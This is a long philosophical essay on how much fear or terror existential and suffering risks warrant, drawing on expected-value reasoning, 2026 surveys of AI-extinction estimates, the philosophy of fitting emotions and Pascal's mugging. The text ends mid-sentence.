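# How afraid should we be of existential and suffering risks?

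## What are these risks, and why might their size seem to call for terror?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited sources include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than all that has existed on Earth so far. Philosophers, forecasters and a few research groups study both, largely to work out what governments and donors should do about them. It is a separate question how people who take the risks seriously should feel. Some people multiply how bad such an outcome would be by how likely it is, get a very large number, and conclude that terror is the correct response.

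### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to threats that could cause human extinction. Later writers quote his definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The definition needs its second half because extinction alone picks out the wrong set of events. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. She also lists disasters that would leave people alive: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a world dictatorship that never ends, and a climate so altered that the Earth can support far fewer people from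 then on. She provisionally counts any event as an existential catastrophe if it would be about as bad as early extinction, or worse.

The benchmark is useful only to people who think early extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves reports that philosophers dispute this. If the goodness of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in it, the loss of all later generations is immense. "Person-affecting" views tie badness to what happens to particular people, so on these views it is less clear how much it matters that later generations would never exist. The deaths of people now alive count on either view.

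### Suffering risk, and where the two overlap

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 introductory talk, classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals an outcome would affect, from one person to everyone alive, all future generations or all sentient life. Severity is how bad the outcome would be for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but has the smallest possible scope. Human extinction would affect every future generation and remove everything valuable from the human future. The outcome of an s-risk would be wider in scope, since it could affect beings other than humans, and more severe, since it would add something bad rather than only remove what is good. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, likewise contrasts s-risks, which would create bad conscious experiences, with most existential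 risks, which would drastically reduce the number of conscious experiences.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways such suffering might arise. It could be a side effect of some other aim, someone could cause it on purpose, or it could occur in nature without anyone's intervention. Factory farming is the guide's nearest precedent for a sudden rise in total suffering. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020, and hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer. A future equivalent might involve digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether such minds can suffer.

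Most s-risks are also existential risks, because a future full of suffering would fall drastically short of what humanity could have achieved. But the risk of early extinction without great suffering is existential without being an s-risk, and some s-risks may not be existential. An example in the 2017 talk is a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard that future as fulfilling humanity's potential, in which case the risk of it would be an s-risk but not an existential one.

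Bostrom's 2002 paper used probability as a third dimension of a risk's size. The two-scale map leaves it out, so an s-risk is by definition among the worst outcomes, however likely or unlikely it is.

### Expected badness

The expected badness of a risk is how bad the outcome would be, multiplied by the probability that it happens. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that some danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected death toll is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million. That figure is an average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

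A safety programme that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million expected lives, and a government could compare that with what a vaccination campaign would achieve for the same money. Greaves describes how, with stakes this large, even a tiny reduction in probability could plausibly score very highly in such comparisons, making these risks a top priority. The figure is far larger if it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived later, but only people who think their absence is a loss would include them. Deaths are the wrong unit for s-risks, and moral views differ on how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness.

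Even when deciding what to do, we can't go by the size of a bad outcome alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk talk sets out a deliberately flawed argument: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, therefore the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The argument fails because probability also matters, as do tractability (how much an effort would achieve) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). The speaker rejected the argument even though it supported the organisation's main purpose, which was to reduce s-risks.

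Nothing so far bears on how we should feel. An insurer can multiply the cost of a house fire by its probability and set the premium without feeling afraid, while the householder may lie awake over the same figure. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. To show that one of them has made another kind of mistake, we would need a further premise about what fear should track.

### How likely are they?

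Public argument about the probabilities in 2026 has centred on AI, and estimates vary widely. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 researchers and experts on "the end of humanity", which it defined as advanced AI causing, before 2050, human extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the most pessimistic answers, at 60–80%. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group thought that nobody knows enough to give a figure. An average would mean little because the poll was small and the answers differed so much.

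In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, collecting forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, as Korzekwa and co-authors report. Half of those who answered its question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species put the chance at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of that question.

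Because of this wording, a researcher who puts 5% on humans losing control, and almost nothing on their dying out, gives the same answer as one who puts the whole 5% on extinction. Multiplying that answer by 8 billion gives the expected deaths only for the second researcher. The Swedish question has the same problem, as does "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) found that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says any estimate is a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

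Other forecasters ask about more precisely defined events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, in May and June 2026. The institute asked them about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and about one on that scale that AI directly causes. Killing 10%, some 800 million people, would be unprecedented but not necessarily existential, because humanity might recover. Bloomberg considers the institute's surveys the best attempt it knows of to estimate such risks. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays, in Greek, Bloomberg's view that the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone is that nobody knows, and that the second best is "probably not", though the odds remain worryingly high.

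Individual estimates by insiders get more attention than surveys do. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at the developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. He knows the technology well, but his figure is one person's judgment about an event with no precedent, and other well-informed people reject it. Together, these estimates are reason not to treat the danger as negligible, but they don't support a precise number.

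Estimates of suffering risks are even rougher, and any percentage quoted for them is a personal guess. The two texts from the Center on Long-Term Risk give comparisons instead of figures. The 2017 talk argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both depend on technologies that people already take seriously. The later guide judges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Both claims can be true, because the guide's concerns only the worst cases, but either one alone would give a reader a very different impression. The guide also gives reasons to think s-risks very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. But it also argues that advancing technology could give future agents the power to cause suffering on a vast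 scale without wanting to.

### Fear, anxiety and terror

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote, "I am scared, sad, and angry." Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected this remark and others like it in November. It added that many premises behind such warnings remain hotly contested, and that even the community issuing them does not consider the extreme outcomes inevitable. The word "scared" can describe several different states, which need separate names.

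Fear is a response to danger, such as a cyclist's fear of a dog running at her. Anxiety is a response to an uncertain bad outcome, such as possibly being made redundant next spring, and often has no single object. Terror is fear so intense that a person can think about little else and may be unable to speak or move as she wishes. Existential and suffering risks are uncertain and mostly lie in the future, so much of what people call fear of them is closer to anxiety. Anyone who argues for terror is claiming that we should feel the most intense of these three states.

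Each word can also refer to a passing episode or to a lasting disposition. An episode usually involves a racing heart. A disposition is a tendency to have such episodes, along with certain thoughts and habits, and it persists between episodes. A man who has feared flying for twenty years is still afraid of flying when he is asleep. Similarly, a person might fear human extinction for decades but feel that fear acutely only a few times a year.

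### Three standards for judging a feeling

A doctor finds a lump on a patient's neck, takes a sample and promises the result in ten days. The patient is afraid. Her fear is *fitting* if its kind and strength match what she fears, whether or not it does any good. There is a real chance of a serious illness, so some fear is fitting. Her fear is *useful* if it helps her reduce the risk or help others. It was useful when it got her to see the doctor, but once the sample is in the laboratory, it can do nothing more until the result arrives. Her fear is *prudent* if having it makes her life go better on balance. If it keeps her awake for ten nights, it probably isn't prudent.

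Fear can also be useful when a person's evidence doesn't support it, as hers would have been if a baseless rumour had frightened her into the check-up. So calling terror "the correct response" to a risk could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### The argument for terror

With these terms in place, the inference from expected badness to terror can run as follows.

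1. The expected badness of existential and suffering risks is enormous.
2. The right strength of fear is proportional to the expected badness of its object.
3. Lesser dangers already warrant strong fear.
4. So existential and suffering risks warrant terror.

Step 1 assumes that badness adds up across people and that the probabilities are not negligible. This step is hard to reject for extinction. Even a chance of one in ten thousand, far below most of the figures above, means 800,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The step is much weaker for s-risks, because no one has a defensible probability for them and the argument has to rely on the amount of suffering at stake. Whether that is enough when the chance may be tiny is a separate problem.

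Much more depends on step 2. It assumes that an emotion fits only if its strength is in proportion to the relevant quality of its object (the proportionality condition), and that for fear this quality is expected badness. Philosophers of emotion contest both assumptions. Step 2 also counts badness impartially, as a total for the whole world, although people ordinarily fear for themselves and those they care about. And it implies that a danger decades away warrants as much fear as one in the next room if their expected badness is equal.

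Step 3 draws on ordinary cases, such as a car skidding towards a pedestrian who has a one in ten chance of dying. Nobody would call her strong fear a mistake, yet she faces only a tenth of an expected death. The example of 80 million expected deaths is 800 million times larger. Nobody can feel fear 800 million times as strong as hers, so the argument works only if fear has a maximum, terror is at or near it, and anything so far above an ordinary danger warrants it. The pedestrian's fear must also be fitting because of the expected badness, rather than because the car is close, moving fast and heading for her.

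The conclusion follows only if "warrant" means the same thing throughout, and the meaning that suits the first three steps is "make fitting". On that reading, a person could accept the argument and still doubt that terror would make her life better or anyone safer. The conclusion also leaves unclear how long terror is warranted. An episode of terror takes over the body and cannot go on for years, while these risks may last for decades. So the argument supports at most a disposition to feel terror whenever the risks come to mind.

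## Must fear be proportional to badness times probability?

According to Step 2 of the argument for terror, the right strength of fear depends on expected badness. Many philosophers of emotion agree that stronger fear suits more fearsome things, but it doesn't follow that a thing's fearsomeness is its badness multiplied by its probability.

### Wrong shape and wrong size

*The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, describes two ways an emotion can fail to fit its object, which Fritz explains in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*. An emotion has the wrong *shape* if it presents its object as having a quality the object lacks. A woman's envy of a rival for a promotion he never received has the wrong shape, as does a man's fear of a harmless insect. An emotion has the wrong *size* if the object has the quality but the emotion is too strong or too weak for it. If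 the rival did get the promotion, but it left him barely better off than the woman, bitter envy would be too strong.

Someone who tells a frightened friend that AI could never kill everyone is criticising the shape of her fear, whereas someone who agrees that it could but still thinks she should calm down is criticising its size. The argument for terror is about size, so it needs more than evidence that the danger is real.

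Mason holds in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that an emotion is fitting only if its object merits that kind of emotion, and merits it to a degree proportional to the emotion's strength. In one of Mason's examples, Josephine feels only slightly ashamed of something very shameful. She is right to feel shame, but her shame is too weak to fit. Mason adds that a range of strengths may often count as proportional, rather than a single correct one.

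In mathematics, two quantities are proportional if doubling one always doubles the other. Cases like Josephine's show only that a very shameful act merits more shame than a slightly shameful one, which would also be true if the fitting amount of shame rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The proportionality condition also doesn't specify what makes a thing fearsome.

### What makes something dangerous

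In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) defines the danger that fear responds to as a "non-trivial" probability of harm or damage to something valued, meaning a probability above zero and below one. By this definition, fear is the right kind of response to a 5% chance of human extinction, but also to a 5% chance of a bruise. Blatter explains when fear is appropriate at all and gives no rule for how strong it should be.

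Blatter multiplies one probability by another, but he never multiplies by how bad the outcome would be. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the stock market has crashed, and a 20% chance that a crash would ruin her. The chance that a crash has ruined her is then 10%. To get expected badness, she would have to multiply that 10% by how bad ruin would be.

His definition also fits poorly with expected badness when harm is certain. Expected badness keeps rising until the outcome is certain, but Blatter thinks fear is no longer the right emotion at that point. If the harm has already happened, sadness fits better. If it is still to come but nothing can stop it, he suggests that dread, terror or despair might fit better, though he admits this is more controversial. By "terror" he means an emotion that includes some despair, not just the most intense fear. Such terror might suit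 Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.99%, but it would hardly suit someone who puts the chance at 5%.

Mason quotes *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), in which D'Arms and Jacobson describe dangerous things as "sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad" to merit our complete and immediate attention to avoiding them. Read literally, this sets separate minimums for likelihood and for badness, so no amount of badness would make a sufficiently unlikely outcome dangerous. If the two are multiplied instead, enough badness can make up for any shortfall in probability, and an outcome a million times worse could be a million times less likely and still be just as dangerous. The choice between these readings matters most for suffering risks, where the stakes are largest and the probabilities least known.

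Risk researchers disagree about whether risk is expected badness. *'The harvest of despair'* (Ware and Whittington 2020), an essay on fear of natural disasters, lists several current definitions. Some writers equate a risk with its expected badness, others with the probability of the unwanted event or with the event's cause. Ware and Whittington prefer to ask how easily the event could happen. They imagine a road with few accidents but many near misses, and argue that drivers are right to call it dangerous because so little would have to change for someone to crash. A statistician could reply that the near misses are evidence that a crash is more probable than the accident record suggests, in which case expected badness can also explain why the road is dangerous. Even if that reply succeeds, the definition of danger as expected badness remains contested.

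So none of these authors is committed to the view that fear should be proportional to badness times probability. Someone could still defend it by pointing out that we should fear the likelier of two equally bad outcomes more, and the worse of two equally likely ones. But countless other formulas also give both results, such as multiplying the probability by the square root of the badness, and they give very different answers when the badness is enormous.

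### Fritz's case for widespread anxiety

Calm might be a mistake even if fear need not be proportional to badness times probability. Without relying on any formula, Fritz argues that we ought to feel a great deal of anxiety, where "ought" means that the feeling fits the situation. He writes about anxiety rather than fear, which suits existential risks.

He begins with what he calls the Simple View, which says that anxiety about an outcome is fitting if and only if the outcome would be bad and the person's evidence leaves it unsettled whether it will happen.

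Fritz uses an example called the Terrible Lottery to show that fear can be fitting even when the probability of harm is low. Someone has mixed a slip of paper bearing your name with 999 blank ones and will draw one. If it's yours, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Your chance of losing is one in a thousand, yet some anxiety seems fitting. Fritz thinks it would still be fitting with 99,999 blank slips, and he invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a worse penalty. A researcher who put the chance of human extinction at one in a thousand would therefore have grounds for some anxiety too.

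A bad outcome might count as "unsettled" whenever its probability is above zero and below one, or only when the evidence makes it irrational to believe outright either that it will happen or that it won't. Fritz doesn't need to choose between these readings, because cancer, a new war and the loss of a job qualify on both. Being murdered by Bigfoot tonight would qualify only on the first, since we can reasonably believe outright that it won't happen. Human extinction this century qualifies on both. The worst suffering risks are harder to classify, because people who have thought about them disagree over whether they are serious possibilities or can be dismissed.

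So far Fritz has shown only that a lot of anxiety would be fitting. He still has to show that something is amiss if we don't feel it. Fit may only permit anxiety, as a restaurant permits smoking on its patio, rather than require it, as the law requires people to file a tax return. If so, a calm person is making no mistake.

Fritz argues that it is more like the tax return. Someone who learns for the first time that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster might feel only the twinge they would feel when a niece running around a playground seems likely to stub her toe. That seems to be a mistake, because the twinge is too weak. Nearly everyone agrees that anxiety can be too strong for its object. If it could never be too weak, so that even the faintest anxiety fit any danger, it is hard to see why the most intense anxiety wouldn't fit any danger too.

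A defender of permission could make the weaker claim that having a badly matched emotion is a mistake, but having none never is. On that view, someone who feels a twinge of fear about the disaster has made a mistake, while someone who feels nothing has not. Fritz finds this unprincipled, because if a twinge is too little, feeling nothing is too little for the same reason.

An obvious objection is that nobody could feel all this anxiety. Fritz agrees, but replies that we often use standards no one can meet. For example, we can judge how closely a sculpture matches its model, even though no sculptor could make a perfect copy. This comparison answers the objection, but it also weakens the practical force of the conclusion. A sculptor who falls short of a perfect copy needn't regret it or try again, and we would need a further argument to show that someone whose anxiety falls short should try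 to feel more. Fritz himself argues that feeling all the anxiety that fits would be imprudent.

Fritz also considers two ways of limiting the demand. The first requires anxiety only about things a person is paying attention to, so someone absorbed in cooking dinner isn't failing to be anxious about pandemics. He worries that people could then escape the demand through wilful ignorance, but he grants the limit for the sake of argument. Even so, anyone who follows the news will pay attention to many possible disasters.

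The other is a threshold, below which anxiety is permitted but not required. Badness alone can't set it, because countless catastrophes have some tiny chance of happening. Fritz suggests that the most plausible threshold would depend on both badness and probability, but he doesn't specify how they combine. He argues that the threshold must be low. In his Dangerous Toy case, a man watches a child play with a toy that has about a 5% chance of slipping and blinding the child in one eye. An unbreakable transparent barrier stops him from intervening. If he watches closely and remains perfectly calm, something seems to be missing from his response.

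Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it is as likely as the injury, and extinction would be far worse. So if the child's danger is above the threshold, extinction is too. This holds for any way of combining badness with probability that gives more weight to worse outcomes. Below 5%, the answer depends on how much extra badness makes up for a lower probability, which this case doesn't show.

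Fritz's examples support more than a twinge of anxiety about existential risk, but none of them supports terror. The man behind the barrier should feel some fear, though nobody would expect him to be too frightened to speak.

### From more fear to terror

Fear, unlike badness, has an upper limit. This is a problem for anyone who might argue that if a one in twenty chance of a child's injury merits anxiety, a danger billions of times larger must merit terror. Suppose we could score fear from 0 to 100, with terror starting at 90, and that 60 is about right for the pedestrian who has a one in ten chance of dying under a skidding car. The earlier 1% chance of extinction was a danger 800 million times larger than hers, so in strict proportion it would merit a fear of 48 billion.

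Even a person in utter terror would score only 100, about one 480-millionth of what the rule requires. By that standard, her fear would be hardly closer to the right amount than no fear at all.

We could instead start with the extinction risk and say that 100 is the right fear score for it. The pedestrian should then feel about one ten-millionth of a point of fear as the car slides towards her. Almost every fear people ordinarily consider reasonable, such as fear of cars, cancer or losing a job, would be a gross overreaction.

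A defender of terror could drop strict proportion and say that we should get as close to the right amount of fear as we can. That brings the extinction risk back to 100 without changing the pedestrian's 60. But the same rule gives a score of 600 to a storm that forecasters expect to kill one person anywhere in the world, so we would have to be as terrified as possible of that storm and of every larger danger.

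The more natural response is to let fear rise more slowly than the danger does. Suppose the fitting level of fear rises by a fixed number of points each time the danger becomes ten times larger. The extinction risk is almost nine such steps above the pedestrian's danger. At two points per step, it would merit a fear of 78, which is strong but not terror. At four points, it would merit 96. Under both rules, greater dangers merit more fear, and the examples from Mason and Fritz give no reason to prefer either rule.

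There may also be no such rule. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, doubt that the size of a fitting response must exactly match its object's degree of value. They do agree that a response can be too large, as when a woman is so surprised to find a colleague wearing the same outfit that she falls out of her chair and can't recover for several minutes. If they are right, we can rule out indifference to extinction even if we can't work out the correct amount of fear.

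### Terror and what it prepares us to do

Mason's account explains how terror's hold on a person's attention and body could make it unfitting even when she is right about the danger.

On a common view, an emotion fits if it represents its object accurately. Mason objects with the example of Tony, whose fear seems out of proportion even though it accurately represents something as mildly dangerous. He can't attend to anything else and feels a very strong urge to get away. An accurate emotion can also seem too weak. Beatrice's guilt accurately represents what she did as a very grave offence, but she has only a weak urge to make amends.

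Mason therefore proposes a hybrid account with two requirements. The emotion must represent its object accurately, and the balance of reasons must support what the emotion motivates the person to do. Only reasons "of the right kind" count, those that bear on whether the object merits the emotion. For example, a dog's size, aggression and closeness all count in favour of fearing it, but a bribe for being afraid does not.

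Emotions have what the psychologist Nico Frijda called "control precedence", meaning they tend to take priority over whatever else a person is doing. When a person is frightened, her heart speeds up and blood flows to her large muscles. She drops what she was doing, focuses on the threat and how to escape it, and is hard to distract. All of this serves the goal of becoming safe. According to Mason, our reasons for attending closely to a threat come from our reasons for pursuing that goal.

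Suppose a woman reads that an engineered pandemic could kill most of humanity within the next thirty years, and feels terror. She may have an accurate idea of how bad that would be and how likely it is. But her body is preparing to run, which would not protect her. Anything that would make her or others safer, such as better surveillance of new diseases, would take months or years and require her to think about many other things. On Mason's account, her terror seems to fail for the same reason as Tony's, although the danger is far greater.

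This argument is easy to overstate. Terror wouldn't help her, but an emotion can be fitting without being useful. Fritz gives a case called High-Stakes Surgery. Surgeons have finished operating on someone you love, who is now equally likely to be healthy or irreparably harmed. You can't learn which for five minutes, and nothing you do will make any difference. Anxiety is still plainly fitting. So if terror of a pandemic is unfitting, it can't be merely because there is nothing to do about it this evening.

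A better version of the argument appeals to the fact that the danger isn't closing in at this moment. The dog is fearsome now partly because it is within easy reach, and the woman's pandemic isn't close in this way. D'Arms and Jacobson also include immediacy in their description of danger, which they tie to what merits our complete and *immediate* attention. This version still allows for terror on some occasions. If the radio announced that nuclear missiles were in the air, a person might have every reason to drop everything and get underground. But she wouldn't have had the same reasons a week earlier, even if nuclear war over the coming decades had been as likely as she believed.

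D'Arms has suggested, against Mason's account, that how dangerous a fear represents something to be may depend partly on how tightly it grips our attention. Tony's fear would then be inaccurate after all, and someone who thinks about extinction without being gripped by it would, in a sense, be representing it as a small danger. Mason replies that people can feel less strongly about an old wrong than they once did and still see clearly how serious it was. If so, a person can also recognise how terrible extinction would be without feeling terror. But, like Beatrice, she might be making a different mistake if she could easily do something about it and felt no inclination to.

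### Fearing for oneself and fearing for everyone

Fear may not respond to worldwide totals such as the 80 million expected deaths in the earlier example. Ware and Whittington quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who says she doesn't fear every catastrophe in the world, even when she knows it is very bad. She fears damage to her own cherished relationships and projects.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of human extinction over the next 20 years, spread evenly. The risk is then about 0.5% a year, because a 99.5% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90% chance of surviving all 20. For any one person, that is an extra 0.5% chance of dying each year, or about one in 70,000 each day.

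National life tables list the chance of dying within a year at each age. The table below adds the extinction risk to three baseline chances, very roughly those of a young adult, someone in their fifties and someone around eighty in a rich country.

| Chance of dying this year from other causes | With the extinction risk added | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.6% | six times as high |
| 0.5% | about 1.0% | twice as high |
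| 5% | about 5.5% | a tenth higher |

This would be a serious danger for the young adult, larger than all her other risks of dying this year combined. But her total risk would only be about the same as that of someone in their fifties, and few people think someone that age should be terrified. The eighty-year-old's total risk would change little. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would roughly double the added risk, to at least 1% a year.

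A personal death rate doesn't capture everything a person might fear on her own account. Extinction would also kill her children and friends, and end whatever she hoped would outlast her. An eighty-year-old with grandchildren might reasonably be more afraid for them than for herself. Even so, her personal stakes would involve perhaps a few dozen people, not 8 billion.

Nussbaum's remark describes what people do fear, so it doesn't show that fear for strangers would be unfitting. The man behind the barrier is unrelated to the child with the dangerous toy, yet his anxiety for the child would be fitting. Blatter's definition of danger covers harm to anything a person values, which could include humanity as a whole. But these authors give no reason to think that fitting fear adds up person by person, as expected deaths do.

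There is some reason to think that fear need not be proportional to badness times probability. Achs and Na'aman describe a woman whose friend is competing for a job against a better-qualified stranger. It would be preferable, from an impartial standpoint, for the stranger to get the job, but they think it is fitting for the woman to prefer that her friend get it. If who we are can affect which preferences are fitting, it can plausibly also affect which fears are. A mother who is more afraid for her two children than for two million strangers may then be making no mistake, even though the expected number of deaths among the strangers is a million times greater.

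### Whether fitting fear can fade

A person who first read about existential risk ten years ago may fear it less now, even though she thinks the danger is just as great. If badness and probability alone determined how much fear is fitting, her level of fear would have to be mistaken now or have been mistaken then.

Oded Na'aman argues that a fitting emotion can diminish while its object stays the same. His clearest example is grief. Achs and Na'aman describe a woman whose brother has died. Over the years her grief may fittingly lessen as she finds ways to live with the loss and commemorate him, although his death matters to her as much as ever. Na'aman calls emotions like this "rationally self-consuming", because having felt the emotion for some time is part of what makes it fitting to feel less of it.

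Fritz doubts that anxiety works this way. In his longer version of the surgery case, you hear at eight in the morning that someone you love will have the operation, and you won't learn the result until a minute after midnight. If feeling anxious generally made further anxiety less fitting, it would be fitting to feel less of it at midnight than at noon. But it seems entirely fitting to feel more, perhaps more than at any other time that day.

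The example is a good reply to the view that fitting anxiety always fades with time. It also counts against step 2 of the argument for terror. The possible harm is equally bad at noon and at midnight, and we can suppose that it is equally probable, so its expected badness is the same. If more anxiety is fitting at midnight, something other than expected badness must explain why. Fritz himself notes that defenders of Na'aman's approach could use such cases against the Simple View.

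The only thing that changes during the day is how close the answer is. Existential risks rarely have a set time when we will learn the result, and people may live with them for decades. So the surgery example gives us little reason to think that fear of them should keep rising, or even stay constant. But it does suggest that faded fear could fittingly return when the danger gets closer, as it might during a nuclear crisis.

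Achs and Na'aman think that even a fearsome thing doesn't merit fear from everyone at all times. They cite D'Arms and Jacobson's example of a tiger, which is fearsome but appropriate to fear only when it is nearby and on the loose. Someone reading about tigers at home can know exactly how dangerous they are and still have no reason to be afraid. It is harder to say when fear of existential risks is appropriate, because they threaten everyone and nobody can be sure how near they are.

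## Should a tiny chance of immense suffering frighten anyone?

Some anxiety about a 5% chance that a child will lose an eye is easy to defend. Suffering risks are a harder case, because the suffering would be immense and nobody can say whether the chance of the worst cases is one in a hundred or one in a billion. In December 2010, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over how to feel about such dangers. The argument took place in the comments under *Best career models for doing research?*, a post about working outside a university, and grew out of Roko's basilisk, a speculative claim that a future AI might punish certain people for what they failed to do.

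One side called terror of very unlikely disasters a well-known human failing. Suppose danger A has a 1% chance of happening, while danger B has a one in a million chance but would be 100,000 times worse. If A's badness is 1, its expected badness is 0.01 and B's is 0.1, so anyone who matched fear to expected badness would fear B ten times as much. A commenter who used these figures thought being more scared of B was a mistake, and gave three reasons.

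### What a person can lose, and what everyone can lose

A single person has only so much to lose. Suppose risk A would kill one woman, and risk B would kill her and 99,999 others. Her chance of dying is 1% from A and one in a million from B, so A is 10,000 times more dangerous to her. But B's expected death toll is ten times higher than A's, so the limit on her own losses gives someone who weighs everyone's lives impartially no reason to fear B less.

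Even for personal stakes, her possible losses must be not only finite but small enough for a low probability to outweigh them. Long suffering could be worse for her than death, and one finite loss can be 100,000 times larger than another. For the sake of discussion, the commenter gave Roko's basilisk a chance of one in 100 billion billion. To match a 1% chance of death, the punishment would have to be a billion billion times worse for her than dying. Someone might believe a punishment could be that bad, but she would need a reason to.

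B is also only one of countless remote possibilities, and a person who is terrified of it has rarely checked the others. Someone who avoids flying because of a remote chance of a crash may drive instead, which is more dangerous. A government that prepares for one remote disaster can make the same kind of mistake, so this reason applies to impartial stakes too. But it supports spreading our attention across remote dangers rather than ignoring them, because a thousand separate dangers, each with a one in a million chance, add up to about a one in a thousand chance that at least one will happen.

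The commenter's remaining point was that fear affects the person who feels it but doesn't settle what she should do. She might fear losing everyone she knows as much as losing everyone alive, and still do far more to prevent the larger loss. The point holds for both kinds of stakes, because the commenter didn't dispute the expected badness, only that fear has to rise with it. On its own, the point shows that extreme fear of B may be neither useful nor prudent, but not that it is unfitting.

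### Dangers that sound silly

The other side in the exchange thought that caution about severe penalties was sensible, and that the real mistake was to assume an idea "obviously" couldn't be dangerous. One commenter joked about the fate of early humans who wanted to find out whether the sabre-toothed tiger was friendly. Few people die by approaching tigers, but only because few approach them, and those who do are quite likely to die. The example therefore doesn't show why a one in a million chance should terrify us.

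Still, the warning has some support. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes a "silliness heuristic": people reject a message that resembles silly ones, whatever its merits, partly because taking it seriously might make them look foolish. *Don't Worry* discusses nuclear chain reactions, which do not normally run on their own in nature. Engineers can make them run by slowing the neutrons down, as in a reactor, or by choosing an isotope that fast neutrons can split, as in a bomb. So good evidence that something can't happen under known conditions may not apply once people deliberately change them.

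Laughing at a suffering risk involving digital minds doesn't show that it is improbable, but many ideas that sound silly are also false. Physicists could run experiments to find out whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but nobody can yet do anything comparable for most suffering risks.

### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* describes a variant known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for $100 and promises to repay him with an infinite sum tomorrow. If Pascal thinks there is any chance that the stranger will keep his promise, the expected gain from paying is larger than $100.

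The problem arises even when the promised payoff is finite. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger is honest, and the stranger promises a quadrillion dollars. The expected payment is $1,000, ten times what Pascal would hand over. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the stranger can always promise more. Pascal can avoid this only if the probability he assigns to the stranger's honesty falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

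The stranger could threaten people instead of promising them money. If expected badness determined how afraid we should be, he could make terror fitting for every passer-by just by describing something bad enough. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt step 2 of the argument for terror.

The way we write numbers may make such threats more persuasive. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* points out that people write huge stakes as powers of ten but probabilities as percentages. 10<sup>30</sup> is as easy to write as 10<sup>6</sup>, but a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, so people choose a larger one. But people can pick tiny probabilities carelessly too. The post also suggests that the chance that AI safety work is effective is below one in 10<sup>50</sup>, roughly the chance of picking one marked atom at random from the Earth,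 and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence.

### Three ways to refuse the mugger, and what they cost

Pascal could deny that badness grows without limit. Suppose we score an outcome's badness as *n* / (*n* + 10 billion), where *n* is the number of victims. Ten billion victims would score 0.5, a trillion would score 0.990, and 100 trillion would score 0.9999. No outcome can score more than 1, so a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most a trillionth to the expected badness, whatever the mugger threatens.

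The problem with a limit is that additional victims eventually make almost no difference. On this scale, 100 trillion victims are only about 1% worse than a trillion. Anyone who cares about suffering risks because of their size will find this hard to accept. It is easier to believe that there is a limit to what one person can lose than to believe the same of everyone together.

Or Pascal could treat very improbable outcomes as impossible. The Center for Reducing Suffering finds this plausible but notes that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, seems somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off can also lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose driving one mile carries a one in a billion chance of death, and a driver ignores any chance below one in a million. She can ignore each mile of a 2,000-mile trip but not the whole trip, so whether she should wear a seat belt depends on how she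 divides up the trip.

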